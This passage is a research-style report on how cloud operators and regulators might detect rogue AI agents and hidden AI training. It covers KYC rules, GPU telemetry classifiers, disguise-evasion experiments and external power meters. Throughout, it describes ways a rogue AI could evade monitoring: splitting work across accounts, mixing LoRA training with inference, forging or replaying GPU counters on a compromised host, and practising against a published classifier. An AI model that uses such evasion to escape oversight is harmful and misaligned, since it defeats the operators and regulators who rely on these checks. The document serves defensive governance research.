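Cloud operators have already built systems to detect cryptomining, one kind of unwanted computation among their tenants. Cryptomining earns digital coins by repeating a fixed calculation, and thieves run it on other people's cloud accounts so that they keep the coins while the victim pays for the electricity and hardware. Google reported in November 2021 that 86% of 50 recently compromised accounts on its cloud had been used for mining. In 58% of the cases, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, so the attackers had evidently automated it. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that some victims had run up more than $300,000 in computing fees.

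Operators look for mining by comparing outgoing connections with the known addresses of mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work and share the proceeds. They also watch for quota increases followed by bursts of new machines. Google also scans the memory of tenants' virtual machines for known mining programs and patterns typical of them. The scanner runs outside those machines, from the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical server among customers), so an intruder who controls a virtual machine can't switch it off.

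Google was confident enough in its detection tools to offer certain customers, from 2023, up to $1 million to cover the cost of mining that the tools failed to detect. The offer is a commercial promise, so it doesn't show how much mining the tools detect. The figures on compromised accounts don't show what share of mining goes unnoticed either, because they count only cases that somebody found.

Mining is easier to screen for than AI inference. A few programs do most of it, so a scanner can recognise them. A miner must keep contacting a pool or a coin's network to get paid. The calculation hardly varies, and it usually runs at full load for as long as possible. Most importantly, an ordinary business rarely has a reason to mine in the cloud, and Microsoft's terms, for instance, forbid it without prior approval. Finding a miner is therefore strong evidence that the work is unauthorised.

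Operators can reuse mining detection tools to look for a rogue agent, particularly scanning from outside the tenant's control, but they lack a signature that honest customers don't share. A memory scanner could recognise Qwen and the program serving it, but thousands of honest tenants run the same files. A self-sufficient agent also has no equivalent of a mining pool to contact, and its load may rise and fall with its tasks. If investigators captured a rogue agent with distinctive code or instructions, scanners could search for those, as they do for mining programs. This would help operators find further copies of that agent, but not detect the first one.

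### Know-your-customer rules and who they cover

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and explicitly left inference for later work. It would apply to customers who use about as much computing as GPT-4's training run, which cost an estimated $50 million. They respond to concerns about cost by noting that the threshold is high enough that only a handful of customers would face the checks.

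A rogue agent would fall far below such a threshold. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues estimate would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. At the same rate, two H100s would need about 7,400 years, and 10,000 would need eighteen months. The footnote about worm-like AI is therefore in some tension with the rest of the proposal, because such a system would probably begin with small purchases that would not trigger a check.

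The US government has focused on screening foreign customers. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign account holders. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024, would have done this and also required reports on large AI training. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the duties would extend to foreign resellers of American cloud services. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition objected to parts of the rule and argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would be reasonable for honest customers, but it wouldn't catch a rogue one, which would certify whatever was required.

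By late 2026 the US government had moved furthest on chips used by Chinese companies. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) made "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain licences to send chips to China. Another rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions.

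The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies across data centres that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and that BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide those records, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU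 Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

This rule could improve record-keeping where nobody kept good records before. It is still poorly suited to catching rogue AI, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters and on a scale of 750 H100s, which would rent for $16 million to $26 million a year at small-customer prices. A tenant with two GPUs and a British shell company would fall outside the rule on both location and scale.

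Its legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that the agency had supported a bill that would let it regulate the practice. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22 in January. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

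The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on those who develop and deploy AI systems, and gives cloud operators no general duty to identify their customers. Its best-known computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, applies to training. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, due to apply from August 2026, judicial authorities in one member state who are pursuing a criminal case can order a service provider in another to hand over data it already holds. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders help only after somebody suspects a particular account.

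### Work split across accounts and providers

A threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people broke large sums into smaller transactions. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) asked whether operators could catch developers who use similar tactics to evade thresholds on AI training. They considered long training runs cut into consecutive pieces, runs divided among several clusters at once, and runs disguised as another kind of work.

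Their method first compares each workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. If a workload exceeds any threshold, the operator treats it as possible training. A regulator, or the operators together, then add up each customer's possible training. They combine consecutive jobs, and also simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If a combined total is large enough for a frontier model, somebody inspects the customer.

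Seferis and Fist point out that disguise can't bring a workload's total operations below the threshold, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that the real work needs. They support the method with analysis, not experiments. The method also assumes, among other things, that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them verify customers and share the results. The only failure case they identify is training in which the separate parts exchange almost no data.

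That failure is normal for inference, because fifty copies of an agent can work in fifty accounts and exchange only a little text. The thresholds would not catch them either. Seferis and Fist suggest a first cut-off of 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times lower than the reporting threshold, but an account with two H100s would take about 74 years to reach it at the rate Heim and colleagues assume. The speed cut-off should be low enough that a frontier run would take three or four years, which works out at roughly 3,700 to 4,900 H100s. Two GPUs in one server also need no fast link to another machine. The method would correctly classify each of the fifty accounts as "non-training" and never add them together.

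The assumption about ten providers also fails, because many firms can rent out two GPUs. Operators could still pool information about identities and payments. Egan and Heim worry that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, although American authorities have said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Two operators could use it to discover that they have both rented GPUs to a customer with the same passport number, but it would not help if the agent had used a different passport each time.

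### Privacy and encrypted memory

A cloud operator usually cannot read a tenant's files to check for a rogue workload without breaking its own promises to customers. Heim and colleagues report that cloud companies typically cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data, by design, and Egan and Heim describe confidentiality clauses as intrinsic to the business. A hospital or law firm could hardly use a cloud whose staff searched its files for rogue agents. European data protection law also limits the collection of personal data to what a stated purpose requires.

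Confidential computing prevents the operator from reading a tenant's memory. The processor encrypts the memory while it is in use, and the operator does not hold the key. Google's memory scanner for cryptocurrency mining can't inspect machines protected this way. A rogue tenant could rent one to keep its data private, but so could a bank, so the choice is not evidence of a rogue workload. The operator can still see the bill, the command log, and the volume and destination of traffic. It may also have some readings of GPU activity and power, which can help classify the work.

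The same hardware that protects memory might one day help the defender, because it can also sign a statement about which program it has loaded. A customer could then prove that it runs a particular model without revealing any data. Heim and colleagues see promise in this, and Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary features into chips and servers would take two to four years. A rogue tenant would not volunteer such a proof, so operators would have to require one from every customer.

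### Whether operators should inspect customers more closely

The most convincing reason for stricter checks is that they produce better records. Heim and colleagues stress that records linking usage to real people make it possible to attribute an incident afterwards, even if nobody spotted the workload in advance. Identity checks also make it harder to spread a workload across accounts, because each new account takes another accomplice or another set of stolen or forged documents. Operators can act on what they learn by closing an account at once, or by slowing it down and asking for an explanation, as a bank does with an odd transfer. However, Heim and colleagues judge that operators cannot currently block a specific model without seeing customers' code or data.

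The main objection concerns scale. Egan and Heim could call the burden low because their scheme covered so few customers. Extending it to everyone who rents two GPUs would bring in students, small firms and hobbyists. Compliance has been expensive for banks and has not stopped criminals from using shell companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Errors would also fall on people with little means of contesting them. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying workloads may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

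If large American operators demand passports, a rogue tenant can go to a small firm abroad that accepts cryptocurrency, or use a stolen account whose real owner has already passed the identity checks. Strict sign-up rules may therefore shift rogue workloads from accounts they rent themselves to other people's accounts and machines. That may be an acceptable trade, because the owner of a stolen account may notice the bill. But because of this shift, a drop in suspicious sign-ups would be poor evidence that rogue AI had become less common.

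Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with light checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones above the training threshold. The light checks matter more for rogue inference, and they would probably help more with tracing than with detection. Thorough investigation of a small tenant would make sense only if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as abuse complaints, a card reported stolen or usage that contradicts the stated purpose. These checks could not distinguish a patient agent from a legitimate start-up if its company had no record of wrongdoing, its bills looked normal and it had no victims.

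## Classifying a workload from the GPU's own readings

A tenant whose company, payment card and bills all look normal could still be running almost anything on its rented GPUs, but the operator can also check the GPUs' own readings. NVIDIA GPUs report basic activity data through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, and this data is enough to recognise training with high accuracy. Nobody has yet used it to tell a rogue agent from an honest customer, since both mostly run inference.

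### From nine counters to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari built their training detector on nine NVML counters, which they read once a second. Two counters give the percentage of time the GPU and its memory were busy. The others give the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the computer. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the workload, and none contains a customer's data or model.

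The software divides the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds. A 30-second window holds 270 numbers, which the software condenses into 166 features, or summary measurements. Most are ordinary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread. Fifteen features measure how regularly the load repeats, by comparing a counter with a delayed copy of itself. If x_t is the reading at second t and m is the average over the window, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is:

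r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

If a GPU's power peaks every ten seconds, r(10) is high because each peak lines up with the next, and r(5) is negative because peaks line up with troughs. The remaining features include how fast memory use grows, how much power the GPU draws for a given utilisation, and how long it sits idle.

Regularity helps identify training because training repeats the same step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates training with a characteristic frequency and inference without one. However, the detector takes only one reading a second, so it can't directly track training steps shorter than two seconds.

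The 166 features go into a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and ends with an estimate of whether the window shows training. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of labelled examples, so the trees make different errors. Averaging their estimates cancels many of these errors and gives a probability of training. The operator chooses the threshold at which this probability raises an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers would set it higher.

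Simpler methods were less accurate than the forest, which reached 98.2%. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with a fixed weight for each, reached 89.8%. Combinations of features evidently matter. A person reading the same data might likewise interpret high power differently depending on whether memory use is growing or flat.

For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari use two forests. The first classifies the workload as machine learning or not, and the second classifies machine learning workloads as training or inference. The second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so a tenant can't pass training off as inference just by matching the levels typical of inference.

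### How accurately it recognises training

The experiments covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of them. Another 352 were inference runs, with models of up to 671 billion parameters. In the remaining 185, the GPU was idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptomining or video rendering.

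With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. The same test produced the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-positive rate used in the earlier worked example. No run was split between the training and test data, but the classifier had often trained on other runs of the same program. When the researchers kept whole programs out of the training data, in a test that used only undisguised programs, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That figure is a better guide to a cloud, where tenants keep bringing programs that are new to the operator.

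The classifier remained accurate on new hardware if it had been trained on a variety of GPUs. After training on eight GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Large operators own many kinds of GPU, so they could avoid this problem more easily than small ones.

Accuracy was already 98.15% with five-second windows. Five readings can't show a ten-second rhythm, so ordinary training must be recognisable mainly from its levels and from quick changes. A simple cut-off would still fail to separate training from other work. In a separate analysis on an H100, the researchers chose 286 configurations of non-training work and calculated their arithmetic intensity (calculations per byte fetched from memory), which fell within the range typical of training for 101 of them.

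All these tests used NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, with at most eight in one server. Other makers' chips probably show usable patterns too. *Minos* (2026) groups workloads on AMD's MI300X by how their power draw varies, although its purpose is power management and it did not test for hidden training.

### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether training could be disguised to evade the classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, each time designing disguises against the current classifier and then retraining it on the disguised examples. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected in three cases: before it had seen any disguise from that round, after it had learned from examples of the same disguise, and after it had learned only from other disguises.

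| Round and type of disguise | Before retraining | Same disguise seen | Only other disguises seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2: using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3: mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4: combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4: spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
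| 5: designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A disguise stops working once the defender has examples of it. The last column matters most because a real evader would use a new disguise. In that column, 15 of the 20 families had detection rates of at least 90%. The hardest family to detect from the first four rounds, training at very low utilisation, still had a 59% detection rate, and this disguise makes training slow.

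The fifth round assumed that the evader had studied how the classifier works internally. The least detectable family in that round, at 43%, mixed a lot of inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. That figure comes from three small-scale variants and may change with more testing. The researchers describe the scenario as a disaster for governance, equivalent to someone stealing the regulator's classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but a rogue agent could rent a GPU, train its own version from the published code and practise evading it.

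Training was easier to detect when it was spread over several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have relied on its effects on power, utilisation or PCIe. The detection rate doesn't depend on this explanation, but predicting whether the result will hold on larger clusters does.

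The classifier therefore performs best against a developer hiding a large training run, which needs many GPUs. A rogue agent could modify itself by fine-tuning a copy on one or two GPUs, where detection is weaker. The researchers wrote every disguise in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test an evader that writes its own low-level GPU code, as a capable AI system might.

### Why the backward pass is hard to hide

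Training uses more energy than inference on the same tokens because it adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Software can't skip the backward pass, because that pass computes how to change the weights.

A power reading alone doesn't show what a GPU is doing, because NVML reports watts and not tokens. The same amount of computation can train a model on one token or run inference on three. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of two GPUs serving a chatbot. The GPUs drew 792 watts at 4 requests a second and 802 watts at 16, but produced 29% more text at the higher rate. An operator who knew only the power could not have worked out how much text the service was producing, or whether some of the energy was going to something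 else.

The energy argument is stronger when the operator can check how many tokens a tenant processed, for example because the tenant bills its customers by the token. Otherwise the classifier needs other evidence. Training programs usually store intermediate results for the backward pass and several extra numbers for each weight, so they use memory differently from inference. In the third round, Rahman and Tajdari added features for cumulative energy and for how closely power and memory use move together. The classifier then detected at least 87% of training mixed with inference, even when its training data did not include that disguise.

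An evader can still dilute the signal by doing less training. The researchers mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. If each training step takes three times as much computation as an inference pass of the same size, running 20 passes per step leaves only 13% of the computation for training, and a one-month run would take nearly eight months. That delay would be ruinous for a developer renting 10,000 GPUs, but a rogue agent making small changes to itself might tolerate it, particularly if it needed the inference anyway.

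### Finer counters at a much higher cost

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed readings to check whether a model is as large or as small as its operator claims, without looking at its weights. The readings come from counters for individual kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. The number of calculations and the amount of data in each kernel depend on the model's dimensions. The software searches for dimensions that would explain the readings but contradict the claim, and rejects the claim if it finds any.

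The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests this on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, with claimed sizes 25% above and below the true size. It also covers the case where an operator splits the model's layers into smaller operations to make the model look smaller.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads from 24 counters with 87–93% accuracy. It also increases running time by 1,200–5,300%, so a ten-second reply would take two to nine minutes. The slowdown comes from Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for debugging GPU programs that was not designed to run all day in a data centre. Wave's accuracy cannot be compared with the NVML classifier's, because Wave examines the inference model while the NVML classifier detects training.

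Spot checks could avoid most of the overhead. Wave's test data covers only two generated tokens per model, so a check could be short. But the profiler normally has to be in place when the program starts, so either the tenant has to cooperate or the operator has to control the tenant's software. Spot checks suit a tenant who has declared a particular model and agreed to occasional inspection.

Wave could then catch a rogue workload that declared a small model but ran a large one. NVML's memory readings alone catch the crudest cases, since a tenant who declares a three-billion-parameter model has no obvious reason to fill 119 gigabytes of GPU memory. Neither method would catch an agent that declared its model truthfully but lied about what it was for.

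### A stand-in miner at zero utilisation

Many monitoring systems start with GPU utilisation, which is easy to misread because it measures the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, regardless of how much of the chip that kernel used. A recent experiment gives another reason to doubt its reliability.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) proposes attaching a monitoring chip directly to an AI processor. To find out what such a chip could detect, the researchers recorded NVML readings from an L40S, a data-centre GPU, under six conditions. A program standing in for training drew 349 watts at nearly 100% utilisation. A stand-in for cryptomining drew 87 watts, about twice the idle level of 45 watts, but utilisation read 0% for the whole five minutes, so a monitor that checked only utilisation would have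 recorded the GPU as idle.

Benda and colleagues' data contradict their interpretation that high clock speeds and raised power at zero utilisation form a signature no legitimate workload shares. Their stand-in for legitimate inference also showed 0% utilisation, with a similarly high clock speed and power below 90 watts. Only PCIe traffic clearly separated the two workloads, at 41 kilobytes a second for the miner and 627 for inference.

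The recordings may also be unreliable. The stand-in miner used the same matrix multiplication code as the training program, yet drew a quarter of the power. Another program was supposed to copy one gigabyte out of the GPU repeatedly, but the recorded traffic averaged 603 kilobytes a second. Even one copy in five minutes would average more than 3,000 kilobytes a second. Either some programs did not run as intended or the counters missed much of what they did. The experiment supports comparing several counters before deciding that a GPU is idle, but it is weak evidence about how real miners behave and gives no detection rate.

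### One inference workload looks much like another

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is meant to flag training, so not flagging a rogue agent that only runs inference would not count as an error. If the agent's readings resembled those of the inference in the tests, the classifier would mistakenly flag about 3% of the agent's windows, no more often than it flags other customers. Flagging all inference instead would produce the large number of false alarms calculated earlier.

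An AI agent's GPU load rises and falls in a way a chatbot's does not, because the agent alternates between generating text and using tools. Luo and colleagues recorded a coding agent working through 50 software tasks on a server with two GPUs, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 while the agent ran commands and tests, and utilisation swung between almost 100% and almost zero. A busy chat service on the same server stayed close to 800 watts. NVML readings could probably separate these two patterns, although Luo and colleagues were studying energy use and did not test a detector.

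Such a detector would find agents, but most agents have permission to run. The one on that server was doing ordinary programming, as many paying customers' agents do. The rhythm would also fade if several agents shared the GPUs. If ten agents each spent half their time using tools, at independent times, the GPUs would be idle only about 0.1% of the time. Sharing is also more efficient, since the single coding agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the busy chat service. A rogue AI with few GPUs would therefore have good reason to run several agents on each, and its GPU readings would then resemble a chat service's even if it wasn't trying to hide.

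The subject of the work seems to affect the GPU's readings even less. When the same model solved problems from two mathematics collections, one considerably harder than the other, GPU energy per token differed by about 0.15%. The difference might be larger for topics outside mathematics.

No published test from 2026 appears to separate one inference workload from another by its purpose or by who is directing it. The closest research tries to identify the model. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes while language models ran on an A40 GPU. Their classifier picked the right model family out of four 89% of the time on average, and did about as well when other programs were running on the same card. The models were small and fairly old, and the classifier had seen examples of all of them. *Privacy Leakage from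 Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a later attack, GhostAccess, that uses traces in the processor's cache to distinguish other tenants' AI workloads with over 99% accuracy. Another attack, *PAGE404* (2026), estimates the length of another tenant's prompt and reply, and was tested with a one-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time.

Knowing the model and the length of its replies could help an investigator who is already looking for a particular agent, but it doesn't show whether anybody authorised that agent. A mixture-of-experts model leaks more information, because the text determines which of its specialised parts run. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes an attack called MoEcho that exploits this to infer features of a prompt and reconstruct the model's output. A cloud operator could in principle use the same technique to look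 for a rogue agent's plans, but that would mean reading customers' text, and the main attraction of NVML monitoring is that it avoids doing so.

Concern about these attacks could also deprive defenders of readings. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided among several tenants. The researchers suggest a narrower fix, allowing only administrators to read the sensors. That would protect tenants from each other while still letting a cloud operator monitor its machines. Even then, the power sensor on a divided GPU measures the whole card, so its readings combine the power use of all the tenants.

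### When the readings can be trusted

All the detection rates above depend on the readings being genuine. This is usually a reasonable assumption for a cloud tenant, which controls its own programs but not the physical server's operating system or hypervisor. The tenant can change what the GPU does, but it cannot falsify the readings the operator collects. The same applies to an intruder who has stolen a tenant's account.

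The assumption fails for some kinds of rental. Many operators assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the driver that supplies NVML readings may then run inside that machine, under the tenant's control. A tenant who rents an entire physical server can control its operating system too. In these cases the operator needs another source, such as the small management computer that servers often have on the motherboard, with its own sensors. Luo and colleagues used one to read total system power once a second. Total system power gives less detail than nine GPU counters, and nobody has tested the NVML classifier on it alone.

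On a compromised machine, an AI with administrator rights could send the monitor false readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that software with control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in log that would expose this. An attacker could also replay an old recording of legitimate inference, which would pass any classifier because the readings came from real inference.

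Rahman and Tajdari set out three conditions under which the readings would remain useful on a host that an adversary controls:

- The monitor must read the counters through a tamper-resistant path, for instance in the GPU's firmware, so that the host's software can't substitute other values.
- The hardware must sign each reading with its own key, and include a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can replay old readings.
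- The machine must check the monitoring software when it starts (secure boot), so that an intruder can't replace the classifier with one that calls everything inference.

Some of the necessary parts exist, such as trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. These could run the monitor, but Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on them, and Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it is unclear whether the environments' security assumptions are acceptable for this purpose. Someone also has to install the protections before the intrusion. They might work in a large data centre under a monitoring agreement, but a university that did not expect a rogue AI on its GPU cluster is unlikely to have them.

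Monfared and colleagues explore a method that doesn't need trusted counters. A verifier sends the GPU a fresh computing puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip, such as the matrix multiplication units or the memory. They present this as a rough indicator, not proof. It can suggest that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but it can't identify the work, and the puzzles use electricity and interfere with legitimate programs. The verifier also has to know that the machine exists and be able to demand an answer from it.

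Even genuine readings have limited precision. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gives an accuracy for power readings (±5%) only on Fermi and Kepler, two generations from the early 2010s, and gives none for the energy counter on the A100's chip. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop GPU with a smart plug and found that, for ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that NVML reported. NVML's readings are therefore accurate enough to recognise a pattern of activity. To detect a few per cent of hidden work by adding up energy, a monitor would need better instruments. On an untrusted host, those instruments would have to be outside the machine, like the current probe that Kimpson attached to a GPU's power supply in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

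## Measuring power from outside the machine

A meter on the power cable avoids the problem of forged telemetry, because an AI that controls a server's software can't change how much electricity the server draws without changing what the server does. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator can fool such a meter only by altering the computation, which usually slows it down.

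An outside meter also provides less information. NVML reports nine counters, while a meter gives a single number, either current or power. A probe on one GPU's cable can take millions of readings a second, but a meter on a building's supply may take ten, each combining the draw of thousands of GPUs. Researchers published four studies across this range of meter positions between September and November 2026. Three tested whether a meter can reveal hidden training, and the fourth calculated how much hidden work of any kind an energy reading could miss. None tested a rogue agent doing inference.

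### A probe on one GPU's cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cable supplying an H200. The probe took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. It can't measure a steady current, so their classifier relies on how the current fluctuates rather than on its size.

They made 930 ordinary recordings of 17 open-weight models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 conditions without AI, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Their classifier used two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari's did, and was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in GPU power during the optimiser update, probably because memory speed limits that step. Nearly all of the signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy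 was still about 95% with only one reading in 256, so a much slower instrument might be good enough.

Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in one of four ways. For each disguise, the table shows the detection rate before the classifier had seen any disguise and after it had learned from the other three. It also shows how much each disguise slowed training on four of the models.

| Disguise | No disguise seen | Other three seen | Speed lost |
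|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

In the hardest case, the optimiser update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changes averages over five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule to detect a single brief, mostly low-frequency dip in current. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so 48–88% is a better guide to how the probe would perform against an unfamiliar one.

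The inference recordings are less realistic than the training ones because they cover only prefill, in which a model reads a whole prompt at once. An agent also spends much of its time decoding, or generating text one token at a time. Kimpson later built two classifiers by Gargiulo and Kulp's method and tried them on his own H200 recordings. The classifier trained without disguises wrongly flagged only 2% of prefill as training, but it missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The one trained with disguises caught that run but also flagged all of the prefill. Some of this may be due to the equipment, since Kimpson's version reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

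### Comparing the current with declared work

A signature check does not need examples of training. It learns only the declared work, meaning the computation the machine is supposed to be running, and flags whatever departs from it.

In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was decoding, prefill and idling, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. He divided the current into five-second windows and gave them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of random features until each window is separated from the rest. An unusual window needs fewer splits, so it gets a higher score. Using separate recordings of declared work, Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive overlapping windows were above the threshold.

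On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. Forty-seven began while an alarm was already on, and the median detection delay for the others was three seconds. A conventional classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same GPU also detected all 188.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and decoding for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during decoding, but 28 minutes is too short a sample to rule out a true rate of up to six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would produce about 2.7 million a day in a fleet of a million GPUs.

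An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously when the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training that discarded its updates and so never changed a model. This breadth could help a defender looking for a rogue agent, because the monitor can also flag undeclared inference. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all of the prefill. He did not test undeclared decoding on a machine whose declared work was also decoding. If a rogue agent used the same model as the legitimate service, the current might not differ.

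The margin between declared and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658. Resampling the recordings that set the threshold could raise it as high as 0.641. Kimpson didn't tune any of his disguises to defeat the check, and an evader who did might close the remaining gap.

### When the reference recording is wrong

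The reference consists of the recordings used to train the forest (the fit) and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson altered each set to find out how the check fails. He calls a failure loud if it causes alarms on declared work, and silent if the monitor misses hidden training without raising such alarms.

If a type of declared work is missing from both parts, the failure is easy to notice. With only decoding in the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. The false alarms are a nuisance, but the owner learns from them that the reference is incomplete and can record it again.

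The failure is silent if a type of work is missing from the data used to fit the monitor but present in the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson removed prefill and idling from the fit but left idling in the threshold recordings. The forest then gave idling high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so its output looked the same as that of a good monitor when there is no hidden training.

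Training that runs during the reference recording also makes detection fail without warning. In the recordings used to set the threshold, 90 seconds of training in half an hour was enough to hide the run in which training and inference shared the GPU. In the data used for the fit, about four minutes of training in an hour hid later full fine-tuning.

An inspector can test for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17% of such training, compared with 100% for the working one. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the shared run. Kimpson therefore recommends test workloads that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would.

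The reference should also cover several days. In a rough test with references made from a single run, the check flagged 29% of legitimate decoding on other days and 11% of legitimate decoding in the rest of the same run.

### One meter for a whole building

A building-level meter can't pick up the fast detail that a board probe records. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that power supplies slow changes at the facility level to about 50 milliseconds. The brief dip used in Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule would mostly disappear from a building meter's readings.

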